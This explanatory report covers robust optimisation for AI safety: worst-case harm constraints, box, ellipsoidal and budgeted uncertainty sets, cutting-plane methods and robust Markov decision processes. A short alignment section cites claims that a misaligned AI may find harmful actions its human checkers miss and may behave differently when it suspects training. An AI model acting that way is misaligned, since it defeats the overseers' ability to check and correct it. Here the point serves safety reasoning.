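# Robust optimisation for AI safety: satisfying constraints in every environment

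## What it means to satisfy a constraint in every environment

Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematical optimisation for problems with uncertain data. The modeller specifies a set of values the data might take, then looks for the best solution that satisfies every constraint for every value in the set. Investors use the method to choose portfolios, and medical physicists use it to plan radiotherapy. AI safety researchers are interested in the same kind of requirement because the harm an AI system does depends on circumstances its developers cannot fully foresee, and some harms are too large for good average performance to make up for.

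A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action given what the system has observed; a trained model is a policy. An *environment* is one complete way the world might respond to the system's actions, including the world's dynamics and the inputs it supplies. For a customer-service model, one environment might contain only ordinary customers, and another a customer who spends the night trying to extract other people's account details. The *objective* measures how useful a policy is, and a *constraint* puts a limit on something, here always harm. The *uncertainty set* is the set of environments in which the constraint must hold. Write x for the policy, u for an environment and U for the uncertainty set. Let f(x) be the policy's benefit, and let g(x, u) be the harm it does in environment u minus the harm limit. The basic problem is then:

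maximise f(x) subject to g(x, u) ≤ 0 for every u in U.

A policy that satisfies the constraint in every environment in U is *robustly feasible*. Robust feasibility guarantees nothing outside U, where *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) assumes the constraint may hold or fail. A policy satisfies the constraint throughout U exactly when it does so in the environment in U that is worst for that policy, so we can replace the list of constraints with the single condition that the largest value of g(x, u) over U is at most zero. The problem in this form is the *robust counterpart*.

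The formula treats the benefit f as certain, but it can also handle an uncertain benefit. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) point out in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* that we can always move an uncertain objective into the constraints by introducing a number t, requiring the benefit to be at least t in every environment, and maximising t. When there are several constraints, the worst environment may be different for each. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis also distinguish robust optimisation from sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst solves the problem for one set of data and only afterwards checks how much the answer would change if the data changed slightly.

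Two other rules are alternatives to the robust one. An *expected-cost constraint* limits the average harm across environments. A *chance constraint*, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced in 1959, allows violations with at most a stated probability. Both need a probability for each environment, or at least for groups of them, while the robust rule needs none. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the three as separate notions of safety with separate methods, and says it is a common mistake to treat safety as a single concept.

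### Three environments, three answers

Suppose a company must decide how much freedom to give an AI system. The autonomy level x runs from 0, where a person approves every action, to 1, where no action needs approval. The benefit is 10x. The harm is x in a mild environment, 2x in a moderate one and 12x in a severe one. The company will accept harm of at most 1.2. Its best guess is that the three environments have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively.

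Average harm is 0.6 × 1x + 0.3 × 2x + 0.1 × 12x = 2.4x, so the average rule allows x up to 0.5. At x = 0.5, harm in the severe environment is 6, five times the limit, but the rule is still satisfied because low harm in the likelier environments offsets it. A 90% chance constraint is even looser. The mild and moderate environments together have probability 0.9, so the limit only has to hold in those two. This requires 2x ≤ 1.2, which allows x up to 0.6 however high the severe harm rate is. The worst-case rule requires the limit to hold in the severe environment too, so 12x ≤ 1.2 and x can be at most 0.1.

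| Rule | Largest x | Benefit | Harm, mild | Harm, moderate | Harm, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm at most 1.2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| Limit holds with probability 0.9 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Limit holds in every environment | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The *price of robustness* is the performance given up by requiring the constraint to hold in the worst case. Compared with the average rule, it is 4 units of benefit out of 5.

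Now add an extreme environment with harm 24x, and give it a probability of one in a million, taken from the severe environment's share. Average harm goes from 2.4x to 2.400012x, which hardly moves the average rule. The chance rule stays at 0.6. The worst-case answer halves, to x = 0.05 with a benefit of 0.5, and it would halve just the same at one in a billion, since probability appears nowhere in the calculation. (The chance rule has a sharp edge of its own. Had the millionth come out of the mild environment's share, the mild and moderate environments would have fallen just short of 0.9 between them, and the permitted level would have dropped from 0.6 to 0.1.)

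The chance rule becomes more like the worst-case rule as a system is used more often. If the company installs the system at fifty sites and each site draws its environment independently from the original three, the probability that no site gets the severe one is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to language model queries. The probability that the riskiest of n queries exceeds a threshold is one minus the n-th power of the probability that a single query stays below it. If a single query has any chance of exceeding the threshold, this probability approaches one as n grows. A developer who wants no breach anywhere in a very large deployment therefore needs something close to a worst-case guarantee over everything that has a real chance of happening.

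*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that a system can stay within a budget on average and still be unsafe on an individual run. If g(x, u) is an average over many runs in environment u, the warning also applies to the robust rule, which then limits only the worst average, not each run. To limit every run, the designer has to count each run's chance events as part of the environment.

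### From Wald's maximin to robust optimisation

Ranking decisions by their worst outcome goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed the idea in papers published in 1939 and 1945 and a book published in 1950. In Wald's *maximin* model, a decision-maker moves first. A second player, usually called Nature, then sees the choice and picks the state of the world that gives the worst payoff. The best decision is the one whose worst payoff is highest. Wald took this two-player setup from game theory, but the second player only represents the decision-maker's ignorance about the state of the world.

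Maximin and the robust constraint are closely related, as the trick with t shows, but they can give different answers. In the same three environments, scoring each policy by benefit minus harm gives 9x in the mild environment, 8x in the moderate one and −2x in the severe one. Maximin on that score picks x = 0, because any autonomy gives a negative score in the severe environment. The harm limit allows x = 0.1, because it tolerates a little harm. So the answer depends on whether the designer treats harm as a limit or as a deduction from value, even at the same level of pessimism.

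Robust optimisation became a subject of its own in the 1970s. The field was motivated by both caution and tractability. An early model by Allen Soyster guarded against every uncertain coefficient deviating at once. The field grew substantially only in the late 1990s, when Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski, and separately Laurent El Ghaoui and coworkers, studied shapes of uncertainty set for which a computer can solve the robust counterpart efficiently.

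A portfolio experiment in the survey by Bertsimas and colleagues illustrates the second motive. Using 300 monthly returns on ten assets, they traded expected return against the probability of losing money. The exact version has a chance constraint, and eight instances of it took about 5.2 hours to solve on a laptop. They then replaced the chance constraint with a requirement of no loss for any return in a set, and solved 600 instances, across three shapes and many sizes of set, in under ten minutes. On the original data, the exact solutions lowered the probability of loss by at most 2–3% compared with the two better shapes. After random changes of up to 2% in each return, at least one robust portfolio did better than the exact one at every return level tried. This was a single random trial, though they call the outcome typical. The robust solutions were not especially conservative here because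 the researchers could vary the size of the set and compare the results. Somebody setting a harm limit for an AI system may be unable to vary the set's size, or may have no data for choosing it.

### Why alignment researchers reason about the worst case

In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, whether good average performance is enough depends on how much harm a single action can do. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, call a setting low-stakes if no single action can be catastrophic and high-stakes if one can. They aim for good average performance in low-stakes settings and try to avoid worst-case failures in high-stakes ones. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Navaie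 mentions aviation's target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but declines to set such a number for AI because it lacks the base rates, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that would make the number meaningful. The same reasons count against chance constraints, since a rule that requires 99.9999% reliability is only as good as the probabilities that go into it.

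Failures too rare to show up in testing can still occur often in deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A failure that occurs with probability one in a million per query has about a one in a thousand chance of appearing in a thousand-query test, but should occur about a thousand times in a billion queries. Jones and colleagues show that the risk of rare failures is partly predictable. From 900 queries they forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

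Deployment often breaks that assumption. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* gives this as the main reason to care about failures rarer than one in a billion, because a tiny probability can grow a great deal when the inputs shift. Paul Christiano (2026), in *returning to arc*, attributes the difficulty to our not knowing how neural networks work. Until we understand why a network succeeds, we don't know which changes to its inputs will make it fail. Average performance on past inputs is weak evidence about performance on future ones, and a constraint over a set of environments at least requires the designer to specify which changes the system has to withstand.

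The strongest argument for ignoring probabilities altogether is that when something is searching for the weak point, the weak point's share of all cases no longer matters much. Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, gives the example of ten smart people who check the actions proposed by an AI with bad aims. The AI will probably find a harmful action that all ten miss, however few such actions there are. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), notes that users may also hunt for catastrophic inputs, with more resources than the developer spent on testing, and that an intelligent system may avoid acting catastrophically when it suspects that it is in training. In the autonomy example, an attacker who can choose the environment raises the probability of the severe case from 0.1 to nearly 1.

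Worst-case assumptions can also make research easier. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes alternating between proposing an alignment method and looking for a plausible story in which it fails. One such story is enough to reject the method, and thinking of one is often quicker than working out how the method would behave in practice. The story can be a simple toy case, since a method that works in the worst case has to work there too. Shlegeris remarks that cryptographers similarly assume an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they know that usually nobody does, because a scheme that works under that assumption works in all the easier situations.

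### The objection: irrelevant or impossible worst cases

Computer scientists have long known that worst-case analysis can lead to poor choices of algorithm. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, credits it with guarantees that hold in every application, but also describes where it fails. The simplex method for linear programming routinely handles millions of variables, yet in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed contrived problems on which it takes exponential time. Worst-case analysis therefore ranks it below the ellipsoid method, which is slower in practice. The analysis is even less useful for comparing rules for managing a computer's cache, because every deterministic rule fails on every request in some sequence, so good and poor rules get the same worst-case result.

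A harm limit can also be impossible to satisfy. If the company's list includes an environment in which harm is 1.5 whatever the system does, no autonomy level satisfies the constraint, not even zero. The rule then gives no way to tell whether 0.1 is safer than 0.9, so an environment that no policy can make safe needs separate treatment. In a 2021 post, Christiano concedes that a worst-case solution to alignment may be impossible, and puts the chance of finding a strategy that even appears to work at 25–50%.

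Roughgarden calls the assumption that inputs are chosen to defeat the algorithm "rather paranoid", but makes an exception for security applications. Much of the disagreement is about how far that exception covers AI. Shlegeris distinguishes between two parts of a single training run, the model and gradient descent. A misaligned model may be working against its developers, so blocking only some of its routes past their checks achieves little. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, has no such aim, so what matters is how often it would produce a dangerous model, not whether it could in principle. Frequency also matters for unlikely accidents, since a hundred independent ways to fail, each with a probability of 1%, give a 63% chance of at least one failure.

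On this view, the worst-case rule is worth using where something searches for failures, or where a single failure is unrecoverable and nobody can defend a probability for it. In other cases it ignores information that the average and chance rules use. Some work that began from worst-case concerns has since adopted a probability target. In 2026, an ARC researcher proposed analysing a model's internal computation to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, without waiting for one to appear in samples, and then training the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This plan has the form of a chance constraint, but it also requires the estimator to be robust to adversaries.

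The basic problem is also easier to solve because it requires a worst-case guarantee only for harm, not for performance. No policy can perform well in every conceivable environment, but a policy that does very little may stay within a harm limit in a great many of them.

### Lists, ranges, infinite classes and sets nobody can write down

How hard it is to check every environment depends on the kind of set they form. One can test each member of a small finite set, such as the three environments above, but some finite sets are too large to list. For example, a language model reads text as tokens, or word fragments, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10 to the power 470 prompts of exactly 100 tokens.

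A constraint can still be easier to check over a continuous set, even though the set has infinitely many members. If the harm rate may lie anywhere between 1 and 12, the constraint stands for infinitely many inequalities, but harm rises with the rate, so checking the constraint at 12 covers them all. If harm instead peaked at an unknown point inside the range, checking the ends would miss the peak. Bertsimas and colleagues note that the robust counterpart of an arbitrary convex problem is in general intractable, although convex problems are usually tractable without uncertainty.

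In a countably infinite class, the members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One example is the class of all computer programs, where each program stands for a hypothesis about how the world responds. If environment n does harm nx, no positive autonomy level x is safe, because any n above 1.2/x breaks the limit. If environment n instead does harm (12 − 1/n)x, the rate never reaches 12 and x = 0.1 is still the right answer. Testing the first million members cannot establish safety in general, because member 1,000,001 may behave differently from all of them, so a proof of safety needs an argument about the whole sequence.

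The last kind of set is one that nobody can specify. The inputs that matter for a general-purpose model are something like what the ARC post calls "plausible inputs for GPT-6", and no formula defines them. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can give full assurance, because the inputs and outputs of capable systems are effectively unbounded. Developers have to write down a stand-in for the set they care about, and the guarantee covers only the stand-in. If the company's list omits the extreme environment, the worst-case rule sets x = 0.1, and the harm in that environment is 2.4, twice the limit.

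## Turning a constraint over many cases into one that can be solved

The harm limit usually consists of infinitely many inequalities, g(x, u) ≤ 0 for each u in the uncertainty set U, and a computer cannot impose them one at a time. The robust counterpart replaces them with the single condition F(x) ≤ 0, where F(x) is the largest value of g(x, u) over U, so the task is to calculate F.

How hard that is depends on the set and on how harm varies with u. *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) lists several easy cases, including sets of only a few environments and ranges over which harm only rises or only falls. If harm is linear in the parameters, the worst case often has a formula, and the classical theory starts there.

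### Three uncertainty sets for one linear constraint

In the constraint a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, the xⱼ are decisions and the coefficients aⱼ are uncertain. Each coefficient can be written as aⱼ = āⱼ + dⱼzⱼ, where āⱼ is the best estimate, dⱼ is the largest possible error, and zⱼ is the positive or negative fraction of that error that occurs. The left-hand side becomes Σ āⱼxⱼ + Σ dⱼzⱼxⱼ. Choosing x fixes the first sum, so finding the worst case means maximising the second sum over the permitted values of z.

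In a *box* set, every zⱼ can be anywhere between −1 and 1, whatever the others are. The maximum has zⱼ = 1 where xⱼ is positive and zⱼ = −1 where it is negative, so the robust counterpart is

Σ āⱼxⱼ + Σ dⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b.

This is Soyster's 1973 model. A standard reformulation replaces each |xⱼ| with a new variable yⱼ and adds the inequalities −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ, so a linear program (a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) remains one.

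In an *ellipsoidal* set, the deviations share a limit on their combined size: z₁² + … + zₙ² ≤ Ω², where Ω is the radius. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second sum is at most Ω√(Σ dⱼ²xⱼ²), and it reaches that value when each zⱼ is proportional to dⱼxⱼ. The counterpart is

Σ āⱼxⱼ + Ω√(Σ dⱼ²xⱼ²) ≤ b.

Because of the square root, this is no longer a linear program. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* that it is a conic quadratic program, a type of convex problem that solvers handle efficiently.

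Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced the *budgeted* set in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). They kept Soyster's ranges but capped the total deviation, so that |zⱼ| ≤ 1 for every j and Σ|zⱼ| ≤ Γ. If the budget Γ is a whole number, the worst case is that the Γ terms with the largest dⱼ|xⱼ| all deviate fully. Which terms those are depends on x, so a solver cannot use the constraint in this form. Linear programming duality gets round the problem. The worst-case sum equals the *minimum* of Γp + Σqⱼ over non-negative numbers p and qⱼ that satisfy p + qⱼ ≥ dⱼ|xⱼ| for every j. The constraint only needs that minimum to be small enough, and if any choice of p and q gives a small enough value, so does the minimum. The solver can therefore choose p and q along with x, subject to

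Σ āⱼxⱼ + Γp + Σqⱼ ≤ b,

and the problem is a linear program again. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) sets out this kind of derivation for any set with flat faces, and uses more general forms of duality for curved ones.

### A hundred equal terms

Suppose a company runs an AI system at 100 sites, with the same autonomy level x at each. The company estimates that a unit of autonomy causes 1 unit of harm at each site, but the true figure could be anything from 0.8 to 1.2. Total harm must not exceed 100.

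| Uncertainty set | Worst case in the set | Counterpart | Largest x |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best estimates only) | every coefficient is 1 | 100x ≤ 100 | 1 |
| Box | every coefficient is 1.2 | 120x ≤ 100 | 0.833 |
| Ellipsoid, radius 3 | every coefficient is 1.06 | 106x ≤ 100 | 0.943 |
| Budget of 30 | 30 coefficients are 1.2, the rest are 1 | 106x ≤ 100 | 0.943 |

The ellipsoid and the budget reduce autonomy by about 6%, compared with 17% for the box. They reduce it less because they leave out the cases in which nearly every site is at its worst. If the deviations are independent and average zero, those cases are rare, since most of the errors cancel. Under these conditions, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of exceeding the limit by exp(−Ω²/2) for the ellipsoid and, in this example, by exp(−Γ²/2n) for the budget. With Ω = 3, Γ = 30 and n = 100, both bounds are exp(−4.5),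 or about 1.1%. They hold for any distribution of such errors within the range and are often loose. If each coefficient is either 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, the true probability is about 0.09%. Increasing the ellipsoid's radius Ω to 5.26 lowers its bound to one in a million and reduces x only to 0.905.

All of this assumes that the coefficients vary independently, which is doubtful here. The sites run the same system, so a flaw that raises harm at one site probably raises it at the others. If every coefficient rises to 1.2 while x is 0.943, total harm is about 113. Suppose a common cause gives all the coefficients the same value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2. Total harm then exceeds 100 whenever that value is above 1.06, which happens 35% of the time, even though each coefficient has the same range and average as before. To cover the case in which every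 coefficient is 1.2, the company would need a radius of 10 or a budget of 100, and either brings x back to 0.833.

The saving also depends on the limit applying to the total. If each site had its own limit of 1, a budget of 30 would not help, because it would still allow any one site's coefficient to reach 1.2, and x would again be 0.833. The ellipsoid with a radius of 3 would do worse, because it allows a single coefficient to reach 1.6, which is outside the range the company believes in, so x would have to fall to 0.625.

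### Measured prices of robustness

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested how much small data errors matter in 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of test problems. They treated coefficients like −15.79081 as uncertain, since nobody is likely to know a physical quantity to that many digits, and treated round numbers as exact. They solved each problem with the data as printed, then changed the uncertain coefficients by 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the original solution now violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. In 6 of those 13, the violation was over 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%.

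A constraint from PILOT4, printed in full in *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009), shows how this can happen. At the optimal solution, a positive term of about 104,958 almost cancels negative terms totalling about 104,935, and the difference just meets the requirement of 23.4. A 0.1% error in the negative terms can change that difference by about 105, four and a half times the requirement. That is the worst case, but random errors of up to 0.1% are nearly as bad. They break the constraint half the time, and in 18% of samples the violation exceeds 150% of the requirement.

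Protecting solutions against errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1% in every NETLIB problem. Evidently there were nearly optimal solutions that didn't rely on such fine cancellation, but nothing in the printed data would lead an optimiser to choose them.

Bertsimas and Sim measured the loss from robustness on a problem with 200 items, where the aim is to pack as much value as possible within a weight limit and each item's weight may be off by 10%. Protecting against every weight being high at once reduced the packed value by 5.5%. A budget that kept the probability of overloading below 0.57%, assuming independent and symmetric errors, reduced it by 1.54%.

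Robustness can appear to reduce performance much more than this. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, designed an antenna out of 40 rings, choosing the strength of each ring so that the antenna would be sensitive in the desired directions and as insensitive as possible elsewhere. On paper, the ordinary optimal design had an unwanted sensitivity of only 0.018. When they simulated errors of up to 0.1% in the strengths, this rose to between 97 and 536. The ellipsoidal design had an unwanted sensitivity of about 0.065 and the box design about 0.11, and both stayed close to those levels even with errors of 2%, twenty times what they were designed for. Those levels are between three and a half and six times 0.018. But nobody could have built the antenna that achieved 0.018, so most of the performance lost to robustness existed only on paper. When a safety constraint appears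 to greatly reduce an AI system's performance, it is likewise worth checking whether the unconstrained system would have performed as well outside the conditions in which its developers measured it.

### When a solver can handle the counterpart

An optimisation problem is *tractable* if some algorithm solves it in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proved that the counterpart of a linear program is tractable for any bounded set that linear inequalities describe and, under a mild technical condition, for sets with curved boundaries, such as ellipsoids and their intersections.

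This is no longer guaranteed when constraints are even slightly more complicated. If a constraint is quadratic in x, even a box can make the counterpart NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it exists unless P = NP. Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, calls tractability a "rare commodity" outside the linear case. For a quadratic constraint and a box, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an approximation that accepts only robustly feasible solutions, though it may reject some good ones. Any solution it rejects would fail if the box were π/2, or about 1.57, times as large. They regard the approximation as an acceptable substitute because people seldom know the size of their errors that precisely.

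These results rest on two convexity conditions. The first is that harm is convex in x. F is then convex, because the pointwise maximum of convex functions is convex, so a solver that cannot improve x by a small change has found the best x. The second is that harm is linear or concave in u, and U is convex. A search for the worst environment then cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is less harmful than the true worst case. Neither condition generally holds for neural networks, because harm is a complicated function of both their parameters and their inputs.

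Losing concavity in u is more serious for safety than losing convexity in x. Without convexity in x, training may settle on a less useful model than necessary, but an exact calculation of F would still show whether that model is safe. If concavity in u is lost, the calculation of F becomes unreliable. A rectified linear unit, a common component of neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and two of them can compute |u|, which is not concave. Suppose the harm is |u|, the limit is 1.2, and u can be anything from −1 to 1.5. A search that starts at −0.5 and moves uphill stops at −1, where the harm is 1, so the model appears safe even though its worst-case harm is 1.5. Checking both ends of the range would find the worst case here, but with 100 inputs a box has about 10³⁰ corners, and for a larger network the worst case may not be at a corner.

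Some non-convex problems have enough structure to be solved exactly. *An exact approach for a class of robust nonlinear optimization problems* (2024) handles constraints built from products of linear and concave functions of the uncertain parameters. It combines the cutting-set method described below with branch and bound, which splits a problem into pieces and discards those that provably cannot contain the answer. The combination solved problems that existing methods could not. But branch and bound can take exponentially long in bad cases, and a large neural network has far more uncertain inputs than such problems normally do.

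### Cutting planes

If F has no convenient formula, a solver can add constraints one environment at a time. Mutapcic and Boyd's method starts with a list containing only the best-estimate environment. It finds the best x for the environments on the list, then searches U for the environment in which that x breaks the constraint most badly, and adds that environment to the list. It repeats these two steps until the search finds no violation larger than a small tolerance. Each new constraint cuts off the current solution without removing any robustly feasible one. When the constraint is linear in x, the cut is a flat plane, which gives the *cutting-plane method* its name.

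Suppose the company with 100 sites can set each site's autonomy separately, wants the highest total, and uses the budget of 30. The best estimates allow x = 1 everywhere. The search finds that total harm reaches 106 if, for instance, sites 1 to 30 have high coefficients, so that case joins the list. One optimal response is to switch off those 30 sites and raise the other 70 to 1.43. Both cases on the list are now within the limit, but if 30 of the remaining 70 sites have high coefficients, total harm is about 108.6, which is worse than before. The method needs further rounds to rule out such solutions, until x approaches 0.943 at every site. A developer who retrains a model against a fixed list of known attacks can run into the same problem. Good results on the list mean little until a fresh search has failed to find a violation. (Adversarial training alternates in the same way, with an approximate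 search.)

Since the list never covers the whole of U, the solution at each round has an objective value at least as good as that of the true robust optimum. If an exact search then finds no violation, the solution is both robustly feasible and optimal. Neither conclusion follows if the search is approximate. Mutapcic and Boyd concede that with an approximate search they cannot even be sure whether a particular x is robustly feasible.

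The guaranteed limit on the number of rounds is very weak because it grows exponentially with the number of decision variables. For 50 variables it can easily reach 10 to the power 100. In practice the method typically needed about ten rounds, and the solving steps together took three or four times as long as solving the ordinary problem, not counting the searches for the worst case. For an array of 40 antennas with uncertain positions, the method produced a very good design after 10 rounds and met the tolerance after 20.

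The company can repair an unsafe solution by mixing it with a policy known to satisfy the constraint with room to spare. Under the box set, x = 1 exceeds the harm limit by 20, while x = 0 is 100 below it. Convexity guarantees that a mixture with one sixth of its weight on x = 0 is safe. That mixture is x = 0.833, which happens to be the best answer for the box. Averaging the parameters of a cautious neural network with those of a harmful one carries no such guarantee.

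Cutting planes can also be used when the full counterpart is available. Fischetti and Monaci (2012) found them up to a hundred times faster than the full counterpart on linear programs with budgeted sets. Dunning, Lubin and Bertsimas (2015), in *Reformulation versus cutting-planes for robust optimization*, compared the two more broadly. Neither was consistently faster for sets with flat faces, but the full counterpart was faster for linear programs with ellipsoids. Running both in parallel cut the time to 50–75% of what either took alone. One can also fill the list with environments drawn at random, but the guarantee is then probabilistic rather than worst-case.

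### Who chooses the set

People have to choose the uncertainty set, because no solver can supply it. Ben-Tal and colleagues explicitly assume that decision-makers are responsible for the consequences only when the data fall inside the set they specified. This is reasonable for an investor who chooses the set and bears the losses, but harder to defend for an AI developer. The developer gains from a smaller set, and many of the people who could be harmed when the data fall outside it had no say in choosing it.

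A set that is too small gives false assurance, as the budget of 30 does if all the sites go wrong together, while one that is too large makes the system useless. If the company allowed for coefficients of up to 10, the box would force x down to 0.1. *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) warns of this and notes that only a few kinds of set lead to tractable counterparts. The modeller is therefore tempted to pick a shape because the solver can handle it. For example, an ellipsoid around past data is convenient, but an attacker may choose values outside it.

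Probabilities can help to set the size of the uncertainty set when the errors are random. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski recommend the ellipsoid as a model of random errors only when there is strong reason to believe that large errors are very rare. Often there is no sensible distribution to use. Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that PILOT4 describes a single problem with one true set of data, so the most anyone can state is a range around each printed figure. They compare enlarging the uncertainty set to how engineers make the bars of a railway bridge 30–50% thicker than their calculations require.

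Choosing a set by its performance on existing data can lead to rejecting the one that holds up best when the data change. In the portfolio experiment by Bertsimas and colleagues, the budgeted set looked too conservative on the original returns. When they changed the returns by up to 5%, its results hardly moved, while those of the other sets and of the exact method got much worse.

The developer can at least show how much each choice of budget lowers x. In the 100-site example, x falls from 0.943 with a budget of 30 to 0.909 with 50 and 0.833 with 100. A regulator could use those figures to decide how much protection to require, but would also need to know whether the sites are likely to fail together. That depends on the AI system and cannot be learned from the optimisation.

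## Safe policies when the environment's dynamics are uncertain

The constraints so far have applied to a single decision, such as a level of autonomy. But an AI agent makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects the situations it will face later. An action that is harmless in itself can still lead to a situation where harm is hard to avoid. To keep total harm within a limit, a designer needs a model of how the world responds to each action, and that model is usually uncertain.

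The standard model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step the system is in some state s, the policy π chooses an action a, possibly at random, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Each step also brings a reward r(s, a). Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, scores a policy by its discounted return:

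R(π, P) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …].

Here E is the average over chance events, and the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. We can define total harm C(π, P) in the same way, with a harm c(s, a) in place of the reward, and let b be the harm limit. The uncertainty set U now contains transition probabilities, so each P in U is one environment. This gives four problems:

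| Problem | Maximise | Subject to |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | R(π, P) | no constraint |
| Constrained MDP | R(π, P) | C(π, P) ≤ b |
| Robust MDP | the smallest R(π, P) over U | no constraint |
| Robust constrained MDP | the smallest R(π, P) over U | the largest C(π, P) over U is at most b |

The last of these is the basic robust problem from the start of the report, except that the benefit is uncertain too. Because C is an average over runs, the harm limit does not cap the harm on each run. Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, harm after 500 steps counts for less than 1% of the same harm now. A designer who cares about the long run needs γ close to 1, but Grand-Clément notes that the computation most algorithms need grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

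### Rectangularity

Even a small MDP has too many policies to try one by one. With 20 states and three actions there are about 3.5 billion policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Dynamic programming avoids the search by calculating a value V(s) for each state, which is the best return attainable from there. It starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the Bellman update:

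V(s) ← max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

Each round shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, so the values converge. In a robust MDP, the update also takes the worst transition probabilities:

V(s) ← max over a of [r(s, a) + γ · min over P(· | s, a) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

Suppose an action leads to one of three states, with values 10, 6 and 0. The estimated probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, but the true ones may differ by a shift of up to 0.1 from one state to another. Under the estimates, the expected value is 7.4. In the worst case, 0.1 of probability shifts from the best state to the worst, and the expected value falls to 6.4.

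This calculation treats each state-action pair separately, which is correct only if the choice of transition probabilities at one pair doesn't restrict the choice at any other. A set with this property, called *(s,a)-rectangular*, contains every combination of the transition probabilities permitted at each pair. In an *s-rectangular* set, the choices at different states are independent, but the choices for different actions at the same state may be linked. Dynamic programming is efficient for both kinds of set.

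This convenience makes the analysis more pessimistic. In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, the system moves from a start state to either a good state or a bad state, then returns to the start. One action leads to the good state with probability p and otherwise to the bad one. The other action has these probabilities reversed. Suppose p can be anything from 0 to 1. A policy that chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin on every visit to the start reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. An s-rectangular set preserves this guarantee because it keeps the two actions linked. An (s,a)-rectangular set allows p to be 0 for the first action and 1 for the second, so both could always lead to the bad state. If the harm limit allowed the system to visit the bad state half the time, a safe policy would exist under the s-rectangular set but not under the (s,a)-rectangular one.

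Neither kind of set can express a single unknown that affects many states. A delivery robot's tyres have the same grip everywhere, but a rectangular set lets the grip vary along the route, taking whatever value is worst at each point. Like the box set in the 100-site example, it covers failures with a common cause, but also combinations that cannot happen. Grand-Clément discusses one proposed compromise, known as "lightning does not strike twice", which limits how often the dynamics can deviate from the estimates, much as the budgeted set limits total deviation.

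Without any such structure, calculating the worst-case return of even one given policy is NP-hard, as Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013. If the set of environments is a finite list, one can check a policy by evaluating it in each one, but Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, prove that finding a nearly optimal policy is still NP-hard. Minimising worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best value attainable in each environment, is NP-hard even for (s,a)-rectangular sets, according to *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

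### Putting a price on harm

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is to turn the harm limit into a price. In the robust version, the *Lagrangian* is

L(π, λ) = [smallest R(π, P) over U] − λ([largest C(π, P) over U] − b),

where λ ≥ 0 is the price of each unit of harm above the limit. Training alternates between two steps. The policy changes to increase L at the current price, and then the price rises if the policy breaks the limit and falls if there is room to spare. The procedure aims for the *dual* value, which is the lowest that the maximum of L can be made by choosing λ. The dual value is never below the best benefit that a policy within the limit can achieve (the *primal* value), and the difference between them is the *duality gap*.

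The Lagrangian method works well when there is a single known environment. Benefit minus λ times harm is the return for the combined reward r − λc, so finding the best policy for a given λ means solving an ordinary MDP. The duality gap is also zero if some policy stays strictly within the limit (Slater's condition).

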